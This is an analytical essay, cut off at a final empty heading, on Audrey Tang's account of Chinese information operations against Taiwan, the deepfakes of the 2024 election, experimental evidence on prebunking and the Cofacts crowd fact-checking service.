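# Audrey Tang on Chinese information operations, deepfakes and Taiwan's election defences

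## The threat from Beijing as Tang describes it

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer and public official. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to May 2024 and has been its ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs since October 2024. Much of Tang's work concerns information manipulation, meaning coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence the public, which may use true or false material. Tang argues that a democracy withstands foreign manipulation when its citizens learn to recognise and answer it, and that the state should not filter what people see. The main test case is Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024, held under pressure from the People's Republic of China (PRC), which claims Taiwan as its territory.

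Both of Tang's parents were journalists. Tang came into politics through g0v ("gov zero"), a movement of volunteers who build open-source alternatives to government websites, and took part in the March 2014 protest in which students occupied the legislature for three weeks over a trade agreement with Beijing. The cabinet then took Tang on as a youth adviser. President Tsai Ing-wen made Tang a minister in October 2016, at 35, and in 2022 Tang became the first head of a new Ministry of Digital Affairs, whose duties include cybersecurity. Tang told visiting journalists much of this in June 2025, in one of the many interviews transcribed on archive.tw. The transcripts make it easy to establish what Tang thinks, but they are the testimony of someone who helped run Taiwan's defence against information operations for more than seven years.

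Beijing regards Taiwan as a breakaway province. It would prefer to absorb the island peacefully but threatens force, according to DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024). Relations with Beijing divide Taiwan's parties. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), Tsai's party, resists Beijing's claim, while the Kuomintang (KMT) is friendlier to Beijing. The Taiwan People's Party (TPP) is a younger and smaller rival to both. In January 2024 Lai Ching-te of the DPP won the presidency with about 40% of the vote, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature, according to *Chapter 9 Taiwan* (2024) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Lai has therefore had to govern with an opposition parliament.

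### What Beijing wants

People in Taiwan commonly use the term "cognitive warfare" for a sustained effort by Beijing to change how they think, feel and decide. When a journalist asked in June 2025 what threatened Taiwan's democracy most, Tang named a general message rather than a particular rumour: "Democracy cannot deliver on its promises and only brings chaos." This message can work without anyone believing a lie. Social media favour polarising posts because they hold attention, populist politicians use the extreme voices, and citizens who watch the quarrel conclude that democracy brings chaos.

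In a November 2025 interview with the outlet Visegrád 24, also on archive.tw, Tang gave an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, saying that Beijing pushed two opposing claims about masks. One was that only N95 masks, the highest grade, worked and that the medical masks the government handed out were a placebo. The other was that all masks were harmful, N95s most of all. Scientists could not yet say which was right. Tang said Beijing cared about neither position, because its main goal is "to decimate the trust in the civil society".

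Experts quoted by Chew (2026) in *Tackling doubt and distrust* partly agree. They said that such operations may not be meant to help a particular candidate, and can even take the form of fake support. In October 2026, gushing posters for Puma Shen, the DPP candidate for mayor of Taipei, spread across Facebook fan pages, and a city councillor from another party promptly implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them.

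But some operations do take sides. Before the 2024 election, the network described in Graphika's *Agitate the Debate* portrayed the KMT's opponents as incompetent and corrupt, though it drew little response from real users. Tang said in the same November interview that Beijing wants to support parties and candidates who would welcome its model. Tang added that this had backfired by 2024, when no presidential candidate endorsed the "one country, two systems" formula that Beijing applied to Hong Kong. The National Security Bureau (NSB), Taiwan's top intelligence agency, lists four Chinese aims in its report on 2025, which the Taipei Times (2026) summarised. They are to divide the Taiwanese, weaken their will to resist, make allies less willing to help, and win support for Beijing's position. Tang's account focuses on the first, which is also the one citizens can do most about.

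Tang says that Taiwan has among the lowest levels of social, ethnic and religious polarisation in the world, and that politicians' quarrels have not divided the rest of society. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Fabricating the Facts*, a study based on interviews with Taiwanese fact-checkers, policymakers and analysts, instead found deep polarisation, and traced disinformation more to these tensions than to new technology. If that is right, Beijing is mostly amplifying disputes it did not create, and they would continue if it stopped.

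### The attack of August 2022

Tang says Beijing changed its methods in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei and the PRC fired missiles in response. The fullest account is in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with New York Times*, from about two months before the 2024 vote.

Hackers first put a hateful message about Pelosi on signboards outside a railway station. A commercial vendor ran the signs, so the hackers did not need access to the government's network, but a rumour spread that they had taken over a ministry. Journalists who tried to check this on the ministries' websites found them very slow or had to wait a couple of hours for them to come back. A denial-of-service attack was flooding the sites with automated traffic to exhaust their servers. Tang put the traffic at more than 23 times the previous daily peak. People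 who knew only that the signs had changed and the websites were down had some reason to believe the rumour, and those who could have corrected it had lost their quickest way to do so.

Tang had not seen cyberattack and information manipulation so closely coordinated before the 2022 attack. The first document Tang signed as head of the new ministry opened a consultation on bringing public signboards under the government's cybersecurity rules. A comparable wave of traffic came in March 2023, when Tsai visited the United States. Tang says it received less news coverage because the defences held. Tang also considers the 2022 attack a failure because the stock exchange rose that day.

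The evidence for coordination in this account is the timing, which is consistent with a single plan but also with separate groups of hackers reacting to the same visit. Tang does not name the people behind either half.

### Actor, behaviour and content

Tang sorts defences by whether they examine the actor, the behaviour or the content of the message, and often adds distribution, meaning how the message spreads. For example, on one day in June 2026, 163 Facebook pages carried false alarms, including a claim that presidential alerts had suddenly gone off. A fact-checker examining the content would establish that no alert had sounded. An expert cited by Focus Taiwan examined behaviour and found that 34 of the 383 posts had appeared within five minutes, which suggested that one system was working through a list of accounts. As for the actors, 154 of the pages had administrators overseas, in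 Hong Kong, Malaysia and China.

By late 2023 Tang's ministry was focusing mainly on actors and behaviour rather than content. Tang explained in 2025 that content had always been a poor guide in Taiwan, because the languages on the two sides of the strait are so similar that a story from Beijing needs only slight rewording to pass as local. Generative AI removes the remaining protection, which was the expense of hiring people who knew a particular group's culture well enough to persuade it. Tang told the New York Times that one expert can now train a model that does this with perhaps 80% of the quality, "essentially for free", and holds something like 10,000 conversations at once.

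Those conversations are also private. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with National Review* (September 2023), Tang compared them to a mailing list that sends a different letter to every subscriber. Fact-checkers cannot correct a message they never see. The letter also doesn't have to contain anything false. It can start from a genuine news report and add an opinion chosen to suit the recipient.

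This was a forecast. Tang had seen cloned voices used in telephone fraud, but when the National Review asked about elections, Tang said the season had not really begun. Private persuasion on such a scale would be hard to observe even if it happened. The AI-made videos that investigators later described from the 2024 campaign were posted publicly.

Tang's choice of where to defend has better support than the forecast. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that Meta relies on behaviour and technical traces so that its detection works however convincing AI-generated material becomes. Meta now considers such material nearly standard in influence operations. It also finds that human and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation, and it had not yet seen attackers make extensive use of AI agents that plan and act on their own.

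### Counting the attacks

Tang said in both 2025 interviews that Taiwan had been the world's top target of information manipulation for 12 years, citing V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. *Taiwan most affected by disinformation* (Yang and Hetherington, 2024) reported in March 2024 that Taiwan had topped V-Dem's ranking for the 11th consecutive year, which fits Tang's number if Taiwan also ranked first in the next edition.

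The data are expert ratings from a survey by the Digital Society Project, as its *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) confirms. Experts are asked to what extent foreign governments spread false information in a country. V-Dem's *Disinformation in Taiwan* gives the scale as 0, for often and across all policy areas, to 4, for never. The whole project drew on nearly 3,000 experts for 180 countries when its director spoke in Taipei, according to the Taipei Times (2019). That is fewer than 17 experts per country on average.

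The ranking is based on experts' informed opinions about how often false information is spread, not on a count of messages, and it does not measure how many people change their minds. Taiwanese officials and researchers talk about the problem a great deal, which may partly explain the experts' answers. The question is also about false information, whereas Tang says much of the manipulation is not strictly false.

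Figures for volume come from the NSB, which counts disputed messages, suspicious accounts and attacks on government networks separately. Interviews often combine these counts. Visegrád 24's interviewer opened with "two million cyber attacks a day", and Tang replied that this included "infoattacks" as well. In June 2025 Tang first cited about two million cases of manipulation in the past year, which is close to the official count, and a moment later spoke of millions of cyberattacks and disinformation attempts daily. The NSB's 2.159 million disputed messages for 2024 come to only about 6,000 a day.

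| Period | Disputed messages | Suspicious accounts | Attacks on government networks, daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | about 16,600 | – |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 | about 2.4 million |
| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 | 2.8 million (as of October) |
| January–September 2026 | over 2.5 million | – | 2.58 million |

The message and account figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Taipei Times (2025), and those for 2025 from the bureau's annual report. The daily averages for 2024 and 2025 come from The Record's *Taiwan reports surge in Chinese cyber activity and disinformation efforts*. The 2026 row comes from a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). In 2023 Tang gave a higher figure, around 5 million attempts a day, quoting the head of the National Security Council. That figure may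 well cover more than government networks.

Disputed messages rose by about 48% in the first nine months of 2026, from 1.69 million in the same months of 2025, and already exceeded the total for all of 2025. The NSB linked the increase to the local elections of 28 November, but its own figures only weakly support that link. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the NSB had counted 860,000 messages by the end of the first quarter. That is slightly above the quarterly average for the nine months, so the flow was high from the start of the year and did not build towards the vote, at least up to September. Average daily cyberattacks were a little lower than in 2025, despite a surge to 185.6 million in July.

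A "disputed" message is not necessarily false, although newspapers often translate the term as disinformation. Government agencies received reports of just over 3,200 of the 2.314 million items in 2025 so that they could respond. The NSB's director told legislators in May 2026 that the bureau recognises suspicious accounts partly by behaviour, such as a lack of normal friends or mutual followers (Taipei Times, 2026). A rising count can therefore mean more manipulation, better detection, or both.

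### How firmly the operations lead back to Beijing

The NSB attributes all of this to the PRC, but Beijing has denied spreading disinformation or interfering in Taiwan's elections. Taiwan's police are more cautious than the bureau. In November 2026, a deputy head of the national force told reporters that it was hard to determine whether election disinformation came from China because the people behind it hide their location with virtual private networks. Attribution is also difficult, according to Tang, because toolkits for manipulation now circulate so freely that someone can run an operation with no orders or money from Beijing. This complicates a defence that begins by identifying the actor, and it is one reason to examine closely the cases where investigators have found more evidence than a suspicious post.

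The clearest link to Chinese territory comes from Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March. In the last quarter of 2025 Meta removed 154 Facebook accounts, 23 pages and one Instagram account that targeted Taiwan. About 93,000 accounts followed the pages, which had names such as Taiwan Gossip Net. The operators posed as Taiwanese volunteers and invited readers to send in anonymous grievances about public affairs. They wrote in traditional characters, routed their connections through Taiwan, and spent about $15,000 on advertisements. Meta concluded that the network originated in China but did not name a state body, though elsewhere in the report it attributed a Pakistani network to that country's military. The overview of influence operations in Meta's next report, from August 2026, lists networks from seven countries, none of them China.

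The GoLaxy documents have a closer link to the Chinese state but provide less evidence of what actually happened. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company, in 2010, though Defense One (2025) noted that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of leaked company papers, which the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab later analysed. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the papers describe an extensive database on Taiwan and an "Intelligent Propaganda System". This is the closest documented match to the tailored persuasion that Tang predicted.

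Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military, though a company seeking contracts has reasons to exaggerate. A Taipei Times editorial took the GoLaxy documents to show that the company used AI-generated bots against candidates in Taiwan's 2024 elections. GoLaxy denies doing any election work or running a bot network. According to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The documents are good evidence of capability and intent, but much weaker evidence of a campaign in January 2024. The New York Times also reported that after it contacted GoLaxy, the company removed references to its national security work for the government from its website.

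Private contractors appear in other cases too. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press-freedom organisation, described a marketing firm that ran harmless-looking lifestyle pages for Taiwanese readers and occasionally inserted political messages. RSF's head of investigations called the firm "a private actor close to the Chinese state", in The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026). This closeness does not prove that an official ordered any given post.

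The example with the weakest link to Beijing is a post from a Chinese content farm, a site that produces cheap articles in bulk, that still contained part of an AI prompt. The prompt was for a version of at most 500 words, in traditional characters, for a Taiwanese audience. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) reports that a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history. The line shows that the writers were targeting Taiwan and using AI to do it, but not who was paying them. A content farm may only want readers, although Wang told Chew that such farms tend to switch to Beijing's narratives just before elections. The prompt also included an instruction to preserve historical accuracy, so a fact-checker might have found nothing in the article to correct.

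## Deepfakes in the 2024 election and the case for prebunking

In 2022 Tang and Taiwan's Board of Science and Technology made a deepfake of Tang, an AI-altered video of something that never happened. They filmed how they did it and told viewers that a MacBook was enough to make one and that a phone soon would be. Through 2023 Tang repeated that a familiar face on video, even one that answers in real time, is not proof unless an independent source or a digital signature confirms where the video came from. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, recorded soon after the January 2024 vote, Tang said that deepfakes had appeared in the campaign but had little effect because people had spent two years building up "antibodies".

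Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique, with an example, before someone uses it on them. Its most common form is psychological inoculation, which has two parts according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association. People first hear that someone may try to mislead them, and then why the claim or technique is wrong.

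Tang calls this "the exact same principle as a vaccine", which shows the immune system something like the virus before the virus arrives. The comparison assumes that the practice fake resembles the later ones, but Tang concedes that the technology was not very good when the video was made. It also assumes that enough people see the fake. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, Tang said only that the video went "reasonably viral". The protection also has to last, or someone has to renew it, and it must not turn people against genuine recordings.

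Tang describes the protection in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the interview with the vaccine comparison, Tang said people can now see through a deepfake "at a glance". On the podcast, Tang said that "by content alone, one can never tell". The campaign tested both people's skill at spotting fakes and their habit of asking who sent a video, regardless of how real it looks. The skill becomes less useful as fakes improve, but the habit might still work.

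### What circulated before the vote

On the evening of 16 August 2023, several newsrooms received an email with a 58-second recording. In it, a voice that sounded like Ko Wen-je, the TPP's candidate, criticised Lai's visit to the United States and claimed that Lai's team had paid people eight hundred dollars each to attend a welcoming party. The TPP denied it at once. Experts consulted by a fact-checking group could not determine whether the recording was forged, according to *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, a study by Hung, Fu and colleagues for the Thomson Foundation. Nine days after the email, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that the recording was very probably a deepfake, but did not say who had made it.

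By late December the Taiwan FactCheck Center had found only a few such cases. Li (2023) reported for the centre in *Seeing is not believing* that most misleading recordings were still cheapfakes, which use ordinary editing or put real footage in a false context. One was an old video alleging a rigged count, which had resurfaced with a slightly different caption. Some items combined cheapfake and deepfake methods. In November an obscure YouTube account posted a clip in which Lai seemed to praise a proposed alliance between the KMT and the TPP. Someone had cut the word "not" from Lai's real remarks and had probably also used AI on the voice.

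AI material became more common in the last month. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) describes a recording, spread on YouTube and Facebook, in which a clone of Lai's voice appeared to show him calling himself "immoral Lai" and saying that the DPP was riddled with scandals. Forensic experts confirmed for the centre that the voice was synthetic. A separate video appeared to show the US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing Lai. Its maker had dubbed a synthetic voice over a 2022 interview about Ukraine from a Washington television station. The video probably started on a private TikTok account and moved to Reddit, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT. The lips sometimes didn't match the words, but few people in Taiwan knew what Wittman sounds like. Li does not say who made either fake.

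In a third video, an AI-generated presenter repeated a roughly decade-old rumour that Lai had mistresses and children with them. The centre found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on it. Of these, 98 had first posted between September and December 2022, and they had posted almost nothing else. This is good evidence that one operator prepared the accounts a year ahead, but it does not show where the operator was. The Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some of them run from Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted the AI videos. The videos then reached local groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs.

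Investigators had more evidence about "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Zhang (2024) traced its spread for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*. The document served as a script for videos, though hardly anyone would read it in full. Between 4 and 10 January, linked YouTube channels posted at least 490 videos about it, some with AI presenters, before YouTube suspended the channels. Zhang judged the accounts promoting it very likely part of Spamouflage, a large network with links to Chinese law enforcement. The same accounts had attacked Chinese dissidents in earlier campaigns and mostly posted between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. The document's metadata also indicated that it was made with a word processor few people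 use outside mainland China.

Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) attributes another fake to this network but does not set out the evidence for the attribution. On election day, the network posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse one of the remaining candidates. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. YouTube acted before many users had heard the audio. Microsoft considers it likely to be AI-generated and had not previously seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. For the campaign as a whole, Hung and colleagues consider it unclear whether China was behind the AI fakes.

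### Counting the votes on camera

False claims about the count were the easiest to predict. About a third of the 157 fact-checks that the Taiwan FactCheck Center published around the votes of 2020 to 2022 concerned voting. In 2022 the centre released an "Election Rumor Playbook" so that people would recognise old rumours when they returned.

Tang's main defence here was the way Taiwan votes and counts. All ballots are on paper, and YouTubers aligned with each of the three main parties film the counting. If someone claims that officials cheated at a polling station, people can look for a recording by a YouTuber whose party would have gained from exposing it, so losing voters do not have to trust the government or a fact-checker. Tang told the Yale visitors that this would be Tang's one piece of advice to other democracies.

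Stories about stuffed ballot boxes and invisible ink, familiar from 2020, still spread and caused more heated discussion than before, according to Hung and colleagues. An influencer called Alisasa reposted fake videos and audio on Instagram after the vote. On 14 January the YouTube channel of another influencer, Bit King, carried a 16-minute video in which unofficial observers at polling stations tried to prove that staff had broken the rules. Tang said that a TikTok video alleging a miscount "just died down" and "doesn't go viral at all". That may be true of that one video, but it poorly describes the fraud claims as a whole.

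A fact-checker counted 33 videos about voting, and the centre struggled to trace them quickly or check them with the polling stations. This is a practical weakness in Tang's procedure, because a rival party's footage is of little use in checking a clip until someone knows which station the clip shows. People can also watch the count because they distrust it. The opposition parties had mobilised supporters with the slogan "Take care of your own votes!", and relations between observers and election staff were tense on election day.

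The quarrel may also have faded because, as Tang noted, both opposition parties felt they had won something. Their supporters therefore had less reason to reject the whole election. The paper ballots would face a harder test if a party lost narrowly and gained nothing.

### Did the fakes change the result?

In an assessment published five days after the vote, Zhang wrote that the operations probably had minimal impact. He gave most of the credit to civil society and some to the government, for raising awareness and cracking down on fake polls. He added that effectiveness was hard to assess and that more research on voters' opinions was needed. Taiwan News reported that Doublethink Lab's analysts also found it hard to separate genuine opinion from manipulation. Chen-Ling Hung, the lead author of the Thomson Foundation study, said that warnings from media and civil society had prepared voters,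 according to GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024). These are informed judgements, but none is based on a comparison between people who had received a warning and people who had not.

Austin Wang came closer to measuring an effect on voters. On 9 January, four days before the vote, accounts on several platforms released a Lai campaign video altered with synthetic speech and lip movements so that Lai appeared to admit to having an illegitimate child. Wang found no significant effect on public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him lower afterwards, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025). Interest in the rumour also jumped. The video may not have caused all of this, because an anonymous user had posted a forged DNA test about the same supposed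 child on 7 January, and mainstream media covered the story on 9 and 10 January.

That casts some doubt on Tang's stronger claim that the deepfakes may have backfired. Tang has also said that the accusations of election rigging "all backfired", citing Lai's vote share of over 40%, which was higher than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because Taiwan bans the publication of polls in the last ten days of a campaign, so voters could have moved towards Lai for any reason without a published poll showing it. Many of the fakes also appeared during those ten days. Polls can also be wrong when nobody has changed their mind, for instance because they misjudge who will turn out. If attacks on the DPP had driven voters towards it, the party would probably also have benefited in the legislative election held on the same day, but it lost its majority.

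The more modest claim, that the deepfakes had little effect, is probably right. It does not follow that prebunking was the reason, because there are at least four other explanations:

- **The fakes were crude.** Li found visible flaws in the AI presenter's face and lips, and it was absurd that Lai would call himself immoral.
- **The stories were old.** Someone who had heard the rumour about Lai's mistresses for a decade learned nothing new from hearing an AI presenter repeat it.
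- **The audiences were small.** YouTube removed the Gou audio early and suspended the "Secret History" channels. Taiwan AI Labs, a research group cited by Hung and colleagues, suspected AI generation or synthetic speech in only 3.5% of the 200 most-shared videos in coordinated Facebook groups, which is seven videos.
- **The people who saw them had already decided.** *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* analysed misinformation on Line, PTT and Facebook and found most of it in China-friendly groups. This also fits Wang's finding that the lower ratings came from people who already opposed Lai.

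A deepfake can also fail for reasons particular to a country. *False failures, real distrust* tested a deepfake about an infrastructure failure on about 300 people in the United States and about 300 in Singapore. It slightly raised distrust of the government among the Americans (d = 0.24, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect) but had no detectable effect in Singapore. Tang's campaign was in Taiwan, so it does not explain the Singapore result.

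Hung and colleagues agree that false stories had little effect in the short term. They expect more effect from narratives repeated for years, such as claims that America will abandon or exploit Taiwan, or that a vote for the DPP is a vote for war. Before the election, Doublethink Lab polled a representative sample of voters on stories it had seen Beijing promote. One of its researchers wrote in the Journal of Democracy that Beijing seemed to be making significant progress on two of its main objectives. A poll cannot show that Beijing caused voters' beliefs, since people may distrust Washington for their own reasons. But if Hung and colleagues are right about repeated narratives, a defence against fake videos addresses the smaller part of the problem.

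### What experiments have found

The test closest to Tang's demonstration is in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025). They recruited 1,200 Americans, gave most of them one of five short lessons, and asked everyone to judge 15 images, ten of them fake. People without a lesson recognised 61% of the fakes. Written tips on common errors raised this to 69%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74%. Explaining how AI generates such images, which is nearer to what Tang did, produced no significant improvement. Two weeks later, none of the groups given a lesson did significantly better than the group without one.

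Tang's campaign differed from this in ways that could matter. It dealt with video, came from a well-known minister, and lasted two years. Geissler and colleagues found that the effect of a warning fades, which is a reason to repeat it, as Tang did, but their experiment cannot show whether repetition works.

A broader form of prebunking teaches the persuasion tactics that many false claims share. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested it on 749 American adults, who judged true claims and AI-written false ones. The full briefing covered tactics such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded people that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. On average, it did not significantly improve how well people told true claims from false ones (d = 0.15). For unfamiliar claims, it widened the gap between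 ratings of true and false ones by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, though the plausible range ran from almost nothing to 0.80. This suggests that prebunking would help more against the Wittman video than against an old rumour about Lai.

Gains in a test may not carry over to ordinary browsing. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports that a lesson on emotional manipulation reduced engagement with manipulative posts in a very artificial feed that contained only such posts, but that the effect disappeared with real tweets.

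None of the deepfake experiments had Taiwanese participants. Their results make it plausible that a warning helps for a while, especially with concrete examples, but do not support the idea that a single demonstration leaves people immune two years later.

### Doubting everything

Aza Raskin, a technologist who co-hosts the podcast on which Tang described the 2022 film, objected that if people learn any video might be fake but have no way to verify one, they can only doubt everything. Such a population is also easy to manipulate, and would suit an attacker who wants to destroy trust.

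Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found some support for this worry. In one of their three experiments, Americans watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe, in either a real or a deepfaked video. Some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. On a scale from −3 to +3, the warning cut belief in the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 among those who saw the deepfake. It also cut belief among those who saw the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49 (d = 0.60). It did not make either group more likely to think the video they saw was fake. The warning seems to have made people trust video evidence less without helping them tell real videos from fakes. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such general warnings. The groups had only about 40 people each, and the story was fictional, so the exact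 numbers should be given little weight.

More specific lessons did less damage to people's trust in genuine content. Guo and colleagues found that belief in true claims stayed almost the same across all the groups they tested, and Geissler and colleagues report that their lessons preserved trust in real images. The risk Raskin described therefore seems to depend on what people learn besides the fact that fakes exist.

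Tang replied that prebunking does give people something to do, which is to judge the sender and the sender's behaviour instead of the picture. Tang gave the example of 111, a number that only the government can use to send text messages. Checking the source would also have worked against the Wittman video, since viewers would have found a private TikTok account and an older interview on another subject.

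Checking the sender works less well for leaks. The Ko recording came from an anonymous sender, as a genuine leak might. The broadcaster TVBS tried to verify it before reporting it, which is reasonable for a newsroom with staff to make enquiries. A voter who can only check the sender has to dismiss the recording, and would dismiss a real one for the same reason. This makes it easy for politicians to deny authentic evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that the real bribery video was a deepfake, those participants leaned towards believing that it was fake.

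## Citizens as fact-checkers, pupils and deliberators

Prebunking is part of Tang's broader argument about how a free society should respond to hostile messages. In the National Review interview of September 2023, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang rejected the idea that "only top-down, lockdown, shutdown, takedowns" can protect online life. In a takedown, a platform removes material, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Tang would rather leave most messages up and get people talking about them. In the November 2025 interview with Visegrád 24 on archive.tw, Tang said that every new attack becomes a "social object" that people discuss. Tang calls Taiwan "anti-fragile", meaning that attacks make it stronger.

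One reason Tang gives is that the authorities may be wrong. In an August 2025 interview on archive.tw, Tang discussed the early pandemic dispute over masks and said that removing content can backfire when the science shifts. People whose posts were removed might turn out to be right, and they would also have a grievance. A note beside the post avoids this, because readers can see both and the note's writers can revise it. Tang's example is Community Notes, the footnotes that users of X and other platforms write under each other's posts. In an interview on SayIt, the site for Tang's transcripts, Tang said that these notes use a published design from Taiwan's online consultations. The design favours statements that people on opposing sides accept.

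This is a good argument about disputed science but a weaker one about fabricated evidence, since no later discovery will make a cloned voice genuine. YouTube's removals may also have kept some of the 2024 fakes from being widely seen. Tang does accept some takedowns. In the 2023 interview, Tang approved of a law that makes platforms liable for victims' losses if they ignore a notice about a fraudulent advertisement, which gives them a strong incentive to remove it. Tang mainly objects to a government or a large company deciding which opinions people may see.

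Discussion is also more likely to strengthen a society if people agree on basic facts. Schneider's *Fake Factory*, a report on disinformation in Taiwan, describes "a decoupling of realities within society". People who cannot agree on whether an attack happened may be further apart after discussing it.

### How Cofacts works

Cofacts is the clearest example of citizens adding context. Volunteers from g0v started it in 2016 because false stories were spreading on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app, where outsiders cannot see people's messages. Splice, a media news site, reported that young people often find it awkward to confront older relatives in family chat groups. Billion Lee, a co-founder, said in RNZ's *How Taiwan is leading the way in the fight against disinformation* (2025) that individuals need to act and not just blame the government or China.

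A user who doubts a message can forward it to the Cofacts chatbot or add the bot to the group chat. The bot checks the message against a public database and returns any existing reply. If there is none, the user can submit the message for any registered volunteer to answer. Volunteers label it, for example as misinformation or opinion, and explain why, ideally with sources. Other users vote on the replies, and a message can have several. *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (Chen, 2026) reports that Cofacts does not vet its volunteers or ask for their real names. Instead, it relies on everyone being able to see and dispute what they write.

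The forwarded messages also show what is spreading. Tang said on the Your Undivided Attention podcast that only three or four stories a day go viral, so defenders do not have to respond to every message attackers send. A language model also drafts a first response before any volunteer has looked at the message. Tang said volunteers could train such a model on answers that fact-checkers had approved and rejected.

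That first response can be of little help. One message on the Cofacts site listed new LINE rules that would supposedly begin in March 2026, including a shorter time limit for withdrawing messages unless the user paid. Fifty-seven days after someone reported it, no volunteer had replied. The model's analysis contained advice to check whether the source was reliable, but people who send a message to a fact-checker are already trying to do that. Nobody had visited the page in the previous month, so the message was not going viral.

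In one month of 2023, more than 500,000 people found Cofacts through its website and over 57,000 used the LINE bot, according to Code for All's *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023). So most of its readers seem to look things up without forwarding messages to the bot.

*Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) provides the best evidence on speed and accuracy. It compares Cofacts with two professional services, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen, using data up to 2021. By then Cofacts had more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 replies. When professionals had already covered a story, the median Cofacts reply took 17 minutes, and about half of those replies linked to the professionals' article. When no professional ever checked the story, the median reply took about 12 hours longer. Cofacts answered first on 754 of the 879 new stories that both it and the professionals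 eventually checked.

Zhao and Naaman also found that Cofacts agreed with the professionals on 98.8% of the 321 messages that both sides had judged clearly true or false. But the professionals had judged 309 of those messages false, so someone who called every message false would have agreed with them 96% of the time. The comparison also left out replies that called a message opinion or impossible to check, which make up about a third of all replies on Cofacts. It is reassuring that volunteers so rarely contradicted the professionals, but mistakes seem most likely in the material that the comparison excluded.

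Cofacts also relies on a small number of people for most of its replies. One account had written about 48% of them and eight others about 33%. Cofacts would lose much of its capacity if a few of these people stopped.

Cofacts can check a private message only if someone in the conversation forwards it, and people who believe what they read have little reason to do that. This is a serious gap if persuasion moves into one-to-one conversations with AI, as Tang predicted. Tang's remedy for such persuasion is to warn people in advance. When Chen studied Cofacts, it also had no built-in tools for examining images or detecting AI-generated material, although its developers were working on an AI service.

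### What pupils learn and when they can vote

In 2019 Taiwan's school curriculum moved from "media literacy" to "media competency". Tang uses "literacy" to mean consuming information, perhaps with some critical thinking, and "competency" to mean finding out what is going on together with classmates and producing something from it. Pupils check facts as a group, start petitions, and measure air and water quality, which gives them some idea of the work behind a reliable claim.

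Tang worked on this change as a youth adviser on the curriculum committee, before becoming a minister. Tang recalls making an argument about automation, not Beijing. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had shown that machines would take over routine skills. The committee therefore chose to emphasise curiosity, collaboration and civic care, which it thought machines could not replace.

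As evidence of success, Tang cites the 2022 International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), in which Taiwanese pupils ranked at the top of the world for civic knowledge. The study tests pupils of about 14 on their understanding of public life, which is a different skill from recognising a manipulative message in a family chat. A single high score also cannot show that the new curriculum improved civic knowledge, since earlier pupils might have done just as well.

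These pupils do not account for how voters behaved in January 2024 either. Someone who was 14 in 2022 was 15 or 16 at the time of the election, and the voting age is 20. None of them can vote in a presidential election until 2028. Only voters aged about 20 to 22 could have been at school after the 2019 change, and only for their last few years. Pupils may have passed on what they learned to their parents and grandparents, but nobody has shown that this affected the vote.

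Most voters would have had to learn elsewhere. The Taiwan FactCheck Center and community universities run media literacy training. But Tom Wilson, a public governance specialist in Taipei, wrote in the Taipei Times in June 2026 that such programmes are limited in scale and leave major gaps.

### Humor over rumor

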